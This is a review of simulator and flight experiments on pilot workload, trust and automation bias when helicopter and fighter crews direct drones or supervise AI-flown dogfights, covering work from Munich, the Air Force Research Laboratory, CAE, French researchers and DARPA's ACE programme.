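The designers want the associate to help as little as possible, because pilots who do most of the work themselves should stay aware of the situation and be less prone to complacency. The design also avoids the sudden human takeovers that Bainbridge worried about, because the machine takes over from the human. Its success depends on the program correctly inferring what the crew is doing, but a pilot may be looking at the map while thinking about something else.

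### Two near misses and 45 interventions

Brand and Schulte describe two simulated flights in detail. In one, a commander was following a drone's search of the route and forgot to assign a drone to the next stretch, directly ahead of the helicopter. The associate predicted a workload peak and prompted a separate planning program to take more initiative. The planner proposed the missing task, and the associate accepted the proposal without waiting for the commander because the task was urgent.

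In the other case, a heavily loaded helicopter was taking off from a landing zone as enemy troops approached. The pilot was flying a difficult departure while checking his position on the map, and had not finished the after-takeoff checklist, which included switching on the system that protects the helicopter against threats. The associate classified him as overloaded and finished the checklist itself. He gave the intervention 6 out of 7 for making him feel supported and 5 for how clear its strategy was.

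The researchers also reviewed 45 interventions with the crews. Pilots found 87% of them useful and felt supported in 84%. They considered the type of help appropriate in 93% of cases but clearly understood it in only 78%. They thought the associate had taken away too much work in 11% of cases and given too little help in 14%. Across the trials, it helped with 37 types of task, and Brand and Schulte credit it with preventing the loss of the helicopter several times, either by lowering the landing gear at the last moment or by changing a route shortly before the crew detected a threat.

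These interventions show that software can catch dangerous omissions by experienced pilots, but it is unclear how much it lowered workload, because no crews flew the same missions without it. In 67% of the cases, pilots felt they had enough time to solve the problem, so they might have corrected some of the mistakes themselves. The researchers deliberately made the missions stressful enough to provoke errors that would be rare on an ordinary flight. That was a sensible way to test the software, but it makes it hard to estimate how often pilots would need its help.

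The trials were also small. An early set used seven military helicopter pilots in four crews, with one pilot serving in two of them. They flew missions of about 46 minutes with three drones, after roughly two days of training. Some pilots complained that the associate's actions were hard to predict. Occasionally a pilot and the associate began the same task at the same time, and the pilot then needed time to work out what had happened. The Munich team suggested announcing in advance which tasks the software would take.

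### Planning as the task to relieve

The associate treats planning as a demanding task that can cause overload, not as a use for spare capacity. In one forecast that Brand and Schulte show, replanning the mission while entering the area of operations is the main cause of the predicted workload peak. Raising the planner's level of automation relieves the commander by leaving less of the planning to a human.

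The Munich team tested this planner with four crews. When a threat appeared on the route, the planner suggested a detour. Commanders accepted 13 of 18 suggestions, switched in three cases to an alternative route they had prepared, and replanned by hand in the other two. When the goal of the mission changed in flight, the planner proposed a new helicopter route together with tasks for the drones, and commanders accepted about 90% of these larger proposals. Before take-off, however, they ignored or rejected every small suggestion. Most preferred to receive no suggestions at that stage, although one would have liked the planner to propose a complete plan.

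Pilots in these trials preferred to plan for themselves unless they were short of time, when they wanted a ready-made plan. Replanning a mission for a helicopter and three drones is complex, so using AI for it is almost the opposite of having AI handle routine jobs while the pilot thinks. This may still be a good division of labour, since commanders found the help useful and an adequate route delivered promptly may be worth more than a better one that comes too late.

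It is less certain whether the plans improved. Acceptance rates can't separate good judgement from automation bias, and some pilots said proposals were difficult to understand, especially when the planner recommended something outside the part of the map they were viewing.

A later Munich study, *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022), did compare planning with and without software support. Ten military helicopter pilots managed three drones during six short missions. Other users, such as a convoy on the ground, asked to borrow a drone, and the pilot had to fit each request into the mission plan. Pilots did this by hand in some missions. In others, the software offered a range of workable solutions or proposed the one it rated best.

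The researchers also stopped each simulation without warning and asked pilots to mark the drones' positions on an empty map. The pilots drew an area around each position to show where they thought the drone might be.

| Measure | By hand | Several options | One proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload from the requests (0–6) | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Time to handle a request, in seconds | 25.2 | 17.9 | 16.7 |
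| Average error in drone positions | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |
| Average area of uncertainty | 2.48 | 1.97 | 3.23 |

Giving pilots a choice of solutions saved time but seemed to make the job harder, perhaps because they clicked through the options and had to study a changed map each time. A single proposal was the quickest and least demanding method, but pilots' errors in judging where their drones were then grew about a quarter larger than when they planned by hand. They also drew larger areas of uncertainty, so they seem to have noticed that they knew less.

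Roth and Schulte describe these differences as trends because they were not statistically significant, but their explanation is plausible. A commander who works out which drone to lend has to think about where each one is and what it will do next, and remembers some of this afterwards, while one who accepts a proposal skips that thinking. If the effect is real, a planning aid could make the next decision harder by weakening the knowledge the pilot needs for it, particularly if the aid then fails.

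The time saved was also modest. A single proposal saved about eight seconds per request, and part of that may have come from the button layout, since the controls for working by hand were farther apart. The researchers measured how quickly pilots fitted in a request but did not report whether the resulting plans were better. The helicopter's route was also fixed, so pilots could not use the saved seconds on a larger planning problem.

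The Apache study contains one small example of a crew member using freed capacity for planning. When a crew's mission changed, the gunner handed control of the drone's camera to the ground operator, who scouted the route while the gunner set up the next mission. An expert observer noted this with approval. However, the relief came from another person rather than from AI, and it worked because that person could take back control of the drone.

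### Drones launched from the helicopter

The US Army is testing drones that helicopters carry and release in flight, which it calls launched effects. The term refers to a planned family of small autonomous or semi-autonomous aircraft for reconnaissance, electronic warfare and strikes (Skelley, 2026, *New capability gives Apache ability to control complex unmanned systems*). An Apache released one on 26 February 2026, less than six months after the Army set the requirement (Daniels, 2026, *Apache Helicopter Integrates Launched Effects in Rapid Six-Month Development Effort*). In June, Black Hawk crews launched and controlled several medium-range drones during a three-day test in Virginia (Capability Program Executive Aviation, 2026, *Army conducts successful Launched Effects-Medium Range flight test on Black Hawk*). In July, another Black Hawk launched a drone at a large Army experiment in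 California (Ballew, 2026, *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper*).

Crews have the new job of launching these drones, and may not have the help of a ground operator, as the Apache crews did in the simulator. Army Recognition, a trade outlet, says workload is an issue if an Apache crew has to manage its own drones while fighting and trying to survive. In a Marine Corps test reported in May 2026, troops on the ground instead launched a small drone and passed control to operators aboard a helicopter orbiting miles away (Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps tests using helicopter as mobile drone command center*). If those operators fly in addition to the pilots, the drone need not take any of the pilots' attention, but the helicopter has to carry more people.

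Launching a drone can be demanding in the simulator. In *Effects of Control System Augmentation Level on Pilot Workload and Effectiveness*, Berger, Mansur and colleagues (2024) had six pilots fly scouting missions alone. To raise workload, the researchers required them to stay below 150 feet to avoid a threat warning, climb above 100 feet to launch a drone, and keep the helicopter almost motionless for three seconds if launching from the hover. The pilots rated how busy they were every 30 seconds, and the researchers recorded the highest rating if an answer was more than 15 seconds late.

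The experiment compared older flight controls, in which a computer can make only small corrections, with fly-by-wire controls, in which the computer can move the controls through their full range. The newer system can hold the helicopter's height, position and speed for the pilot. Pilots had a lower workload with fly-by-wire and were better at flying low, keeping to the required speed and completing the mission. They flew the fly-by-wire versions first, so practice in the simulator should have favoured the older controls. Three of the six pilots also changed to a different type of helicopter when they changed controls, which makes their results harder to interpret.

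Some of this automation may reach the helicopters that will direct drones. Defense One (2025) reported that a $43 million contract to let Black Hawk crews operate drones in flight also prepares the aircraft for later flight controls with autonomy and AI features. The pilots in Berger's experiment, however, only had to release their drones and did not direct them afterwards, so the work of supervising them did not offset the relief the pilots felt.

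## Fighter simulator studies

The pilot of a single-seat fighter can hand work only to machines, whereas an Apache gunner who is busy with a drone can let the pilot in the back seat take over the radio. Researchers in the United States, Germany and France have put fighter pilots and other aircrew in simulators to see how they cope with drones, but only one of the experiments described here included flights without them.

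### Navy pilots in close formation

That experiment was a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance* (McMullen and Grass, 2013). The participants were 34 fighter aviators with an average of 1,475 flight hours. Each flew an F-18 simulator in formation with a computer-controlled leader, trying to keep the two cockpits about 80 feet apart. Holding this position takes constant small corrections, so a pilot who looks away soon drifts backward. The researchers used the distance between the aircraft to judge how much the added tasks distracted the pilot from flying.

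After a warm-up, each pilot flew three five-minute sessions. The first involved only flying. The other two, in random order, each added a task. In one, pilots did a job they knew well, finding a tank with the F-18's targeting pod, a camera carried outside the aircraft. In the other, they directed six simulated drones from a tablet mounted beside them. They sent two unarmed drones to photograph four possible missile battery sites, studied the pictures and marked each site as safe or a threat. They then sent armed drones to attack the launchers, and the software always shot down the first two.

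| | Flying only | Flying and using the pod | Flying and directing drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the leader, in feet | 166 | 238 | 281 |
| Average variation in that distance (standard deviation, in feet) | 75 | 100 | 129 |

Directing drones took attention away from flying. Of the 33 pilots in the analysis, 31 stayed farther back when directing drones than when they only flew, and the average difference was significant (p < .001). Practice should have reduced this difference, because the flying-only session always came first.

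It is less clear that the drones took more attention than the pod. The average difference of 43 feet is statistically significant (p = .015), but much of it comes from three pilots who averaged more than 650 feet with the drones. Without them, the averages are 221 feet with the pod and 235 with the drones. Twelve pilots flew closer to the leader with the drones than with the pod. McMullen and Grass also excluded a 34th pilot, who averaged 704 feet during the added jobs, because they thought he had ignored the instruction to stay close, but they kept one who averaged 803 feet with the drones. Either pilot might have been careless about the instruction or overloaded.

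Pilots also rated their workload on a scale that ran from complete boredom to "helmet fire", pilots' slang for being overwhelmed. Nearly all rated flying alone as boring or low. Their ratings for the two added jobs were very similar, with about 55% falling between ideal and too high. This suggests that the pilots didn't feel busier with the drones than with the pod, even if the drones took more of their attention.

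The pod session is the fairer comparison for judging the proponents' claim, because flying is bound to be easier with nothing else to do, and in combat somebody has to find the targets. Although the drones flew themselves, they did not make finding targets feel like less work. They did let pilots achieve more. Pilots took about 47 actions to find and report one tank with the pod, but could search four sites and destroy two launchers with the drones in as few as 36. Of the pilots, 76% completed the drone task. They had long practice with the pod but only a short introduction to the tablet.

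General flying experience made little difference, as pilots with around 3,000 flight hours drifted back about as far as those with 500. The software in this experiment gave pilots little help, since they had to choose a drone for each site and look for launchers in the pictures themselves. Software that recognised the launchers would remove some of this work, but pilots would then have to decide whether to trust its results.

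### Eight German pilots and a swarm

The Munich researchers who developed the helicopter associate also built a fighter cockpit. In November 2019, the University of the Bundeswehr Munich announced four weeks of trials with two German Air Force pilots each week (*MUM-T testing in the jet simulator "Pilot-in-the-Loop"*). The eight pilots trained for two days and then flew six full missions each. As in the helicopter trials, they gave the drones tasks instead of routes, with help from a planning program and an assistant system.

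The missions had three levels of difficulty, and pilots flew each level with two different sets of drones. Some sets included a swarm of about ten cheap drones that the pilot commanded as if it were a single aircraft.

| Mission | Drones | Average NASA-TLX rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Find mobile targets among known defences | Large drones | 34.3 |
| Find mobile targets among known defences | One large drone and a swarm | 29.5 |
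| Find an urgent target among partly known defences | Large drones | 36.5 |
| Find an urgent target among partly known defences | Large drones and a swarm | 36.5 |
| Suppress air defences | Large drones that choose their own targets in an assigned area | 41.8 |
| Suppress air defences | Large drones and a swarm of decoys | 49.0 |

In the search for an urgent target, the swarm more than doubled the number of aircraft under the pilot's command but did not raise the workload rating. It also scanned the target area in 45 seconds, while a large drone needed 225. This is good evidence that workload depends less on the number of drones than on how many things the pilot has to direct separately. A tactical drawback was that enemy missile radars tracked the formation for longer with the swarm (72 seconds versus 17), although two pilots flying without it came under fire.

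When suppressing air defences, pilots felt less workload if their drones could choose and attack missile sites by themselves. The less autonomous set of drones included decoys that provoked the enemy's defences, so a quieter battle may explain part of the difference. The extra autonomy also seems to have made pilots less aware of the enemy. After these missions, three-quarters of them could not say how many missile systems they had met, or of what type. The Munich helicopter trials hinted at a similar problem, as pilots who accepted a single proposal from the planner seemed to lose track of their drones. A fighter pilot who doesn't know which missile systems are left will find it hard to plan a safe route home.

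Questions asked after a flight also test memory, since a pilot may have known about a missile system when it mattered and forgotten it later. In a later Munich experiment, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte asked pilots during the flight where their drones were and timed how long the pilots' eyes took to respond (*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, 2025).

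The 2019 trial is unusual because the researchers estimated how much time pilots spent planning. In the easiest mission with large drones, pilots spent 46% of their time flying and navigating, 53% assessing the tactical situation, 32% monitoring and 27% planning the mission. The figures add up to more than 100% because these activities overlap. The automation evidently left pilots some time to plan, but they spent part of it finding work for the drones. The researchers did not measure how much the same pilots would have planned without drones or grade the plans.

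Schwerd and Schulte, summarising the Munich group's simulator work, report that pilots chose a high level of automation when time was short and took more detailed control to improve the software's solutions. Pilots could also build their own tactical ideas into the mission plan. This is close to what proponents hope for, where software drafts a plan and the pilot uses any spare time to refine it. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also shown that the pilots' changes improved the plans.

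None of the eight pilots ever felt overwhelmed, but they were giving their opinions to the people who had built the system, and moderate ratings can hide strain. In another Munich experiment, pilots on a low-level attack also had to classify pictures sent by drones. As the load grew, they changed how they worked, which kept their performance high and their perceived workload manageable until they had little left to adjust. In an earlier experiment by the same group, pilots working with three highly automated combat drones completed every mission but at times had too little to do.

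### When one of four drones misbehaves

A pilot who loses trust in all the drones after one makes a mistake will check each one, which takes attention. In a 2009 laboratory study, Keller and Rice found that errors by one automated aid lowered people's trust in reliable aids working alongside it. *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* (Mator and Piper) describes an Air Force Research Laboratory experiment to test whether this also happens to experienced fighter pilots.

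Joseph Lyons and his colleagues at the laboratory planned to study sixteen pilots but reported on thirteen, some of them retired. Each pilot flew six missions in a cockpit simulator with four CCAs. All the drones worked properly in two missions, but in the other four, one drone fell behind in the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had to report the error, and if they hadn't done so within 20 seconds, a controller told them about it over the headset. At the end of each mission, they picked a drone to strike an important ground target. They also rated how much they trusted each drone and how mentally demanding it had been to use.

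Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that one drone's error did not significantly reduce pilots' trust in the others. However, pilots found the unreliable drone more demanding than the reliable ones, and they reported lower workload with drones they trusted more. The first workload result is more useful because it shows that even a small, self-correcting fault can take up a pilot's attention. The link between trust and workload is harder to interpret. Trust may reduce pilots' work by letting them check less, but a drone that causes little trouble would also earn high trust and low workload ratings.

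The evidence that distrust does not spread is weaker. A test with thirteen pilots could easily miss a moderate effect, and Lyons said that other researchers need to repeat the work with different people. The fault was also mild. Pilots might tolerate a drone that flew too slowly but lose trust in the whole formation if one fired at a friendly aircraft.

It is sometimes rational for a pilot to let distrust of one drone spread to the others. If a drone falls behind because of a damaged engine, the pilot has no reason to doubt the other three, but if the cause is a software error, drones with the same software may well fail in the same way. The six-week pause in YFQ-42A testing after the April 2026 crash followed this logic, since a miscalculation by one aircraft's autopilot could affect others of the same type. To calibrate trust in a formation, a pilot therefore needs some idea of why a drone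 failed, which is hard to tell from watching it fall behind.

### Identical or mixed drones

CCAs may carry different weapons and sensors, and remembering which drone can do what could add to the pilot's work. The experiment with thirteen pilots included a mild version of this problem. In some missions the drones had two type names and supposedly different abilities, but this made no clear difference to pilots' trust. Lyons thought the missions might not have given pilots enough reason to care about the differences between drones.

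*Evaluating Pilots’ Autonomous Collaborative Platform Command Decisions* (Myers, 2025) describes the laboratory's next experiment, in which pilots had to destroy three ground vehicles with cannon fire and leave before enemy aircraft arrived. Missile sites threatened them along the way, and they used a touchscreen to choose which of four drones to send against each site. In one mission, all the drones started with the same fuel and weapons. In the other, their fuel and weapons differed from the start, and some carried only bombs or only guns and missiles. Each mission lasted at least 45 minutes.

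Seven pilots had completed the experiment when the laboratory published its first results in 2025. The estimated difference in mental workload between identical and mixed drones was 0.07 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% credible interval from −0.09 to 0.21. Even a difference of 0.21 points would have little practical effect in a cockpit.

An estimate based on seven pilots would not normally be so precise. The researchers used Bayesian statistics. They started with a prior, a range of plausible values based on the thirteen pilots in the first experiment, and updated it with the new data. This is sensible if both experiments measured the same thing, but the first group rated how demanding each drone was to use, while the second rated whole missions. The drones in the first experiment also differed much less in ways that affected the mission. The range may therefore be narrow partly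 because a change of name made no difference to the first group.

In the second experiment, a data-entry error also gave the seven pilots a five-point scale instead of the planned seven-point one, so the researchers had to convert their answers. Drones that started out identical became different during the mission as they used up fuel and weapons. The results give no reason to avoid mixed formations, but they are preliminary, and the researchers plan to test sixteen pilots in all.

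### Right and wrong advice about targets

CAE, which sells simulators and training, has tested the effects of bad recommendations from drones. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 28 people in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for directing four CCAs. Half were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had little or no flying experience.

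Participants had to destroy enemy air defences. Each mission contained five possible targets, some of them decoys. The software combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score for each target, and participants were told to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could also open the data from individual drones to check the score. After they attacked a target or dismissed it as a decoy, the tablet showed whether they had been right.

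Each participant flew four missions of up to fifteen minutes. The advice was always right in one mission and always wrong in another. In a third, it was right three times and then wrong twice, and in the fourth it was wrong three times and then right twice. (The paper's outline of the missions gives a different pattern for two of them, but the trust ratings fit this description better.)

During the missions, participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions with mostly good advice and 2.37 in the two with mostly bad advice. When the advice was mostly good, participants also followed it more often and identified targets more accurately. Partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, was 0.58 for compliance and 0.54 for accuracy; researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large.

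People therefore adjusted their trust in the right direction, but this did not fully protect them from bad advice. Everything on the display was either a target or a decoy, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation would have been right. But accuracy fell, which suggests that participants followed some of the bad advice, although a few may have run out of time instead. This looks like automation bias, and it occurred even though participants could check the drones' data themselves.

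They also learned about their mistakes almost at once. A pilot who bombs a decoy in combat may find out hours later or never, and so would probably lose trust in a bad system more slowly and follow more of its advice.

Scielzo and Lin suggest that the first few recommendations in a mission anchored people's trust, which then changed little when the quality of the advice changed. If so, a system that works well for the first hour could be especially dangerous when it starts to fail, much as in the classic complacency experiments. But people who averaged their experience would have given similar ratings, because the mission that began well also contained more good advice than bad. Its errors also came late, when there was less time to record a loss of trust.

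The experiment was also meant to test how workload affects trust and performance. In two of the missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to steer around them. This clearly raised workload ratings in only one of them, and Scielzo and Lin concede that the extra task may not have been demanding enough, so it is still unclear whether busy pilots are more likely to follow bad advice. In the mission that began with three wrong recommendations, participants who reported higher workload followed less of the advice (r = −.51) and identified fewer targets correctly (r = −.45). They may have been rejecting good advice as well as bad, but no similar pattern appeared in the other missions.

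CAE funded the study, which set out to validate a trust scale that the research team had developed itself. The main result is still plausible, since people can be expected to trust good advice more than bad. However, the main analysis combined pilots with novices, some of whom found the F-16 difficult to fly, and this is a bigger problem for applying the result to fighter pilots. The pilots said they trusted technology in general more than the novices did (3.96 versus 3.58 out of 5), but they were also much older (50 versus 33 on average), so age may explain the difference.

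### Practice in checking a drone's claims

Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), at the research centre of the French air force academy, argue in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* that AI will not give crews more time to think. They expect drones to propose so many options that crews will have to decide more often and more quickly, which is almost the opposite of what proponents predict. Their experiment tested whether training helps people with one of these decisions, but did not test this expectation.

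Forty military aircrew, averaging 24 years old, flew a low-level route in virtual reality for fifteen minutes. Every 90 seconds, the cockpit display showed a simulated camera picture of a target and a reference point, with a sentence describing their relative positions. The crew member had ten seconds to say whether the sentence was correct. After the flight, 18 of the 40 practised this task on an ordinary computer for 45 minutes, with feedback after each answer. Everyone flew again the next day.

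| | Trained, before | Trained, after | Untrained, before | Untrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 48% | 25% | 51% | 43% |
| Response time, in seconds | 7.5 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Workload (shortened NASA-TLX) | 14.0 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 13.2 |

Training clearly improved accuracy and speed, but trained crew members did not find the mission noticeably easier than untrained ones did. Workload ratings fell by similar amounts in both groups, probably because everyone was getting used to the simulator. Hurault and colleagues suggest that crew members were rating the whole flight, which would hide a small reduction in workload on one task.

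Before training, the aircrew were wrong about as often as someone guessing at random, who would be wrong half the time because half of the sentences were correct. After training, they were still wrong a quarter of the time. People can be very bad at approving targets when they are also flying low, even though it may look like a small job for the pilot.

Answering one request every 90 seconds, at about 7.5 seconds each, also takes about 8% of a pilot's time. If four drones each sent requests at that rate, the pilot would spend 30 seconds of every 90 answering them, or 24 seconds after training. The six seconds saved would be split into pieces of about 1.5 seconds, too short for planning.

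A real drone would hopefully be wrong much less than half the time, which would make complacency a bigger risk. The training taught people to judge difficult pictures under time pressure, but did not teach them to keep checking when nearly every proposal is correct.

### The missing flight without drones

The Munich, Air Force Research Laboratory and CAE experiments all compared one use of drones with another, so they can't show whether teaming raises or lowers a pilot's workload. Neither can the ATACM simulator data that Andrews used for her model, because those pilots always had three drones. For example, the Munich pilots rated the easiest mission at 34 with large drones, but they gave no rating without drones, so the drones could have added work or reduced it.

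Ratings from other studies can't fill this gap, because people use the scale differently. Army aviators rated the four-task desktop test at about 61, nearly twice the German pilots' rating for a fighter mission with several drones, but the desktop test was probably not that much harder.

Researchers had understandable reasons for leaving out flights without drones. Lyons and his colleagues were studying trust in drones, so they had no need for such flights. Pilots are also scarce. McMullen and Grass estimated that the US Navy had only about 750 current F-18 pilots in operational units, and every extra condition takes more of their time. A mission designed for a fighter and four drones may also be impossible for a fighter alone. In Andrews's model, a lone pilot against four enemies usually destroyed none of them.

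One solution would be to have the same pilots fly the same mission with human wingmen. Air forces already fight this way, so the comparison would show whether a drone needs more supervision than a person. A further condition, in which someone outside the cockpit directs the drones, would separate the benefit of having more aircraft in the fight from the work of commanding them. The Air Force seems able to do at least part of this, because Kendall described simulated battles between pilots with CCAs and pilots without them. Asking both sides to rate their workload would take little extra effort.

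Any such trial would also need more pilots than most of these studies had. If eight pilots each fly with and without drones, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect only if the average change in workload is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the pilots' individual changes. With 34 pilots, an average change of about half the standard deviation is enough. A study of eight or thirteen pilots could therefore find "no significant difference" even when the real difference is large enough to matter.

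Finally, pilots in the trial would need a planning task. McMullen and Grass's pilots did fly without drones, but they were following a leader and had no decisions to make about the route or the wider mission. A simulator could give pilots a harder problem, such as finding a new route to the target after a missile site appears, and researchers could then score the routes.

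## Experiments in flight

Test flights expose pilots to danger and hard turns, which desktop tests and simulators do not. Researchers have measured how pilots cope in the air while software flies, or appears to fly, their aircraft. Companies and the US Air Force have also shown that someone can direct a drone from another aircraft, but they designed those flights to test radio links and controls, not the pilot.

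### AI flies the dogfight while the pilot runs the battle

DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. ACE aims to have AI handle dogfights, in which aircraft fight within sight of each other, while the pilot concentrates on the wider battle. In Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*, Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer with a doctorate from the University of Iowa, said the pilot would become a "fighter manager", ideally with time for more human tasks.

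Proponents are more likely to be right about this arrangement than about drones. Drones give the pilot new tasks, whereas ACE's software takes over one of the most demanding tasks a fighter pilot already has. In the earlier fan-out example, a pilot who spent half the time flying could supervise three drones instead of seven. If AI did the flying, the pilot could supervise seven again, but only if the pilot never had to check on the AI.

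DARPA started with the dogfight because pilots have to master the basic manoeuvres of close combat before they move on to escorting other aircraft or suppressing air defences, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains. A dogfight is also a demanding test of trust, since a pilot who looks down at a map for a few seconds may look up to find the enemy behind them.

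The software improved quickly. In August 2020, AI agents fought one another in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the X-62A, the modified F-16 that had stood in for the drone in Lockheed's Have Raider II. They flew against simulated opponents over several days, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme manager as saying that there were no major problems but some results differed from the simulations. Because of such differences, a pilot who learns in a simulator when to rely on the AI may trust it too much or too little in flight.

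The X-62A later flew real dogfights. The safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time and never needed to, according to Edwards Air Force Base. This is good evidence about the AI's flying, but weaker evidence that a pilot could safely supervise it while managing a battle, because a safety pilot's job is to watch for trouble. The people who missed automation failures in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment had other tasks to do, as pilots would under ACE's plan.

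### The Iowa jets

To study pilots in that situation, DARPA turned to the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. The laboratory flies L-29s, two-seat jet trainers that Czechoslovakia built in the 1950s. The University of Iowa (2026) describes them as rugged and easy to modify to mimic other aircraft, such as an F-16. Sensors in the cockpit record the pilot's bodily responses. According to Kohler, in *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*, two of the jets spent thirty days at Edwards in 2024, partly for Have Fortitude, a project on trust in autonomy, and by then they also had touchscreen displays, helmet tracking and experimental data links.

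*Automating Flight Control* explains that in the early ACE flights, the AI generated control inputs for the L-29 and a safety pilot carried them out. During the flights, the researchers recorded where the participant's head and eyes were pointing. In a more recent Iowa experiment, the researchers only simulated the AI's control of the aircraft.

Both methods let researchers put participants through real combat manoeuvres without trusting their lives to untested software. But a human at the controls may smooth out sudden or odd movements that would alarm a participant if the software made them directly. Participants who know that a safety pilot is on board may also check less than they would alone. Air Force test pilots flew many of these flights, and they may check more than other pilots would because they are trained to look for faults.

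Lockheed used the same jets in an earlier project, ECHOS, in which Iowa pilots manually flew the headings, altitudes and speeds that AI gave them. Defense and Munitions presents this as a way to reduce pilot workload. The AI would relieve pilots of deciding where to go, but they would still have to fly the aircraft, read the cues and judge whether to keep following them.

### How often pilots looked up

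*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a live-flight experiment with nine pilots and nine short combat scenarios. In each scenario, an autonomous agent controlled the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot monitored the agent and did a separate mission-management task.

The researchers wanted to measure trust during the fight instead of asking about it afterwards. They tracked how often pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much pilots looked away from their task to check on it (the cross-check ratio), and pilots' moment-to-moment mental workload. They validated these measures against ordinary trust questionnaires and found that they could serve as indicators of trust.

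In the Army laboratory's desktop test, by contrast, aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used automation. Both results could be right, because a busy aviator may switch automation on without trusting it much and then watch it closely. Where the aviator looks could therefore be a better sign of trust than whether the automation is on.

Each measure can be ambiguous by itself. A pilot may disengage the AI out of distrust or because it is about to lose the fight. A pilot who rarely looks up may be confident, or may be too absorbed in the other task to remember to check. Moment-to-moment workload may rise because the pilot is worried about the AI or because the fight has become harder to follow. Highland and colleagues acknowledge that future work must determine whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low.

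For workload, the cross-check ratio is the most interesting of the three because it comes close to measuring how much attention supervision takes. Suppose a dogfight lasts a minute. A pilot flying it by hand has almost no attention left for the wider battle. If the AI flies and the pilot looks up to check it for three seconds in every ten, 42 seconds are left for other work, in pieces of seven seconds. Checking for only one second in ten leaves 54 seconds, but still in pieces of only nine seconds. To get 20 uninterrupted seconds for a harder problem, the pilot has to leave the AI unwatched for that long, which is enough time for the advantage in a dogfight to change sides.

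The AI was in control in all nine scenarios, so workload cannot be compared with flying by hand. The reduction may well be large, since few pilots could manage a battle on a touchscreen while hand-flying a dogfight. It is harder to tell how much of the freed attention goes back into watching the AI, and these measures are a sensible way to study that.

### When a pilot who isn't flying is still busy

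Pilots' attention also depends on what is happening outside the aircraft. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis from the same university, Thompson (2022) studied which phases of air combat raise or lower workload while an AI pilot is in control. Thompson started from the premise that, even with the AI flying, pilots can take on a second or third task only if their workload allows it.

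The thesis examined factors in the fight, such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions, and factors in the cockpit, such as how many tasks the pilot has and what information the displays show. The public abstract does not rank these factors, but their relative importance matters for planning. If workload rises mainly when the enemy is close, the enemy partly controls when the pilot can think about anything else. A pilot might have a free minute while the two aircraft are far apart and almost no free time once they meet, even though the AI is flying throughout. If the cockpit tasks matter more, designers can do more to reduce the workload.

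The enemy's distance and position would also be convenient signals for adaptive automation, since an aircraft's computers often already have approximate values for both. Software could use them to delay a routine question until the aircraft are farther apart. It would sometimes misjudge the pilot's workload, because pilots differ and a distant enemy can be worrying too, but it wouldn't depend on real-time body signals, which Vogl and colleagues considered too noisy to control their system.

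### A definition of too much trust

SoarTech, a US company, led the first phase of ACE's trust research with support from the Iowa laboratory and others, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. To correct a pilot's trust during a fight, researchers need to define when that trust is wrong. In the conference talk *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, Taylor (2022) presented a definition from the researchers Okamura and Yamada. It compares the pilot's probability of success when doing the task by hand, the AI's actual probability of success, and the pilot's estimate of the AI's probability.

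- Overtrust: believed AI success > pilot's own success > actual AI success
- Undertrust: believed AI success < pilot's own success < actual AI success

Suppose a pilot would win 60% of dogfights by hand. If the AI would win 50% but the pilot believes it would win 80%, he overtrusts it and lets it fly when he would do better himself. If the AI would win 75% but he believes it would win 50%, he undertrusts it and takes over when it would do better.

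The definition is useful for deciding whether the pilot or the AI should fly, but less useful for deciding how closely the pilot should watch the AI. If the pilot in the example believes the AI wins 95% of fights and it wins 75%, he is right to hand over control, so by this definition his trust needs no correction. But he may hardly look up and so miss the one fight in four that the AI is losing, which is complacency that the definition doesn't cover.

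A measure of trust that counts only the dogfight also leaves out the value of the pilot's time. Suppose the AI wins 55% of dogfights and the pilot 60%. Letting the AI fly could still be better if the pilot uses the time to direct other aircraft and stop a second enemy from joining the fight. ACE's case for handing over the dogfight depends on such trade-offs, so pilots who followed this measure would sometimes take back the controls when they were more useful elsewhere.

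SoarTech built three cues into a virtual-reality version of a pilot's helmet display. The first showed whether the AI classed the aircraft's position as offensive, neutral or defensive, and whether that was changing. The second showed the estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The third warned of hard turns before they happened, with a voice alert for the most violent.

Pilots found the first cue useful, although some wanted it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was difficult to calculate and would help only if reliable. The warning of hard turns did not fully work during the evaluation, and Taylor expected it to be more useful in a real aircraft, where the pilot would feel the turns. The designers learned to slow the information down, because the AI reassessed the fight several times a second, faster than a person could follow.

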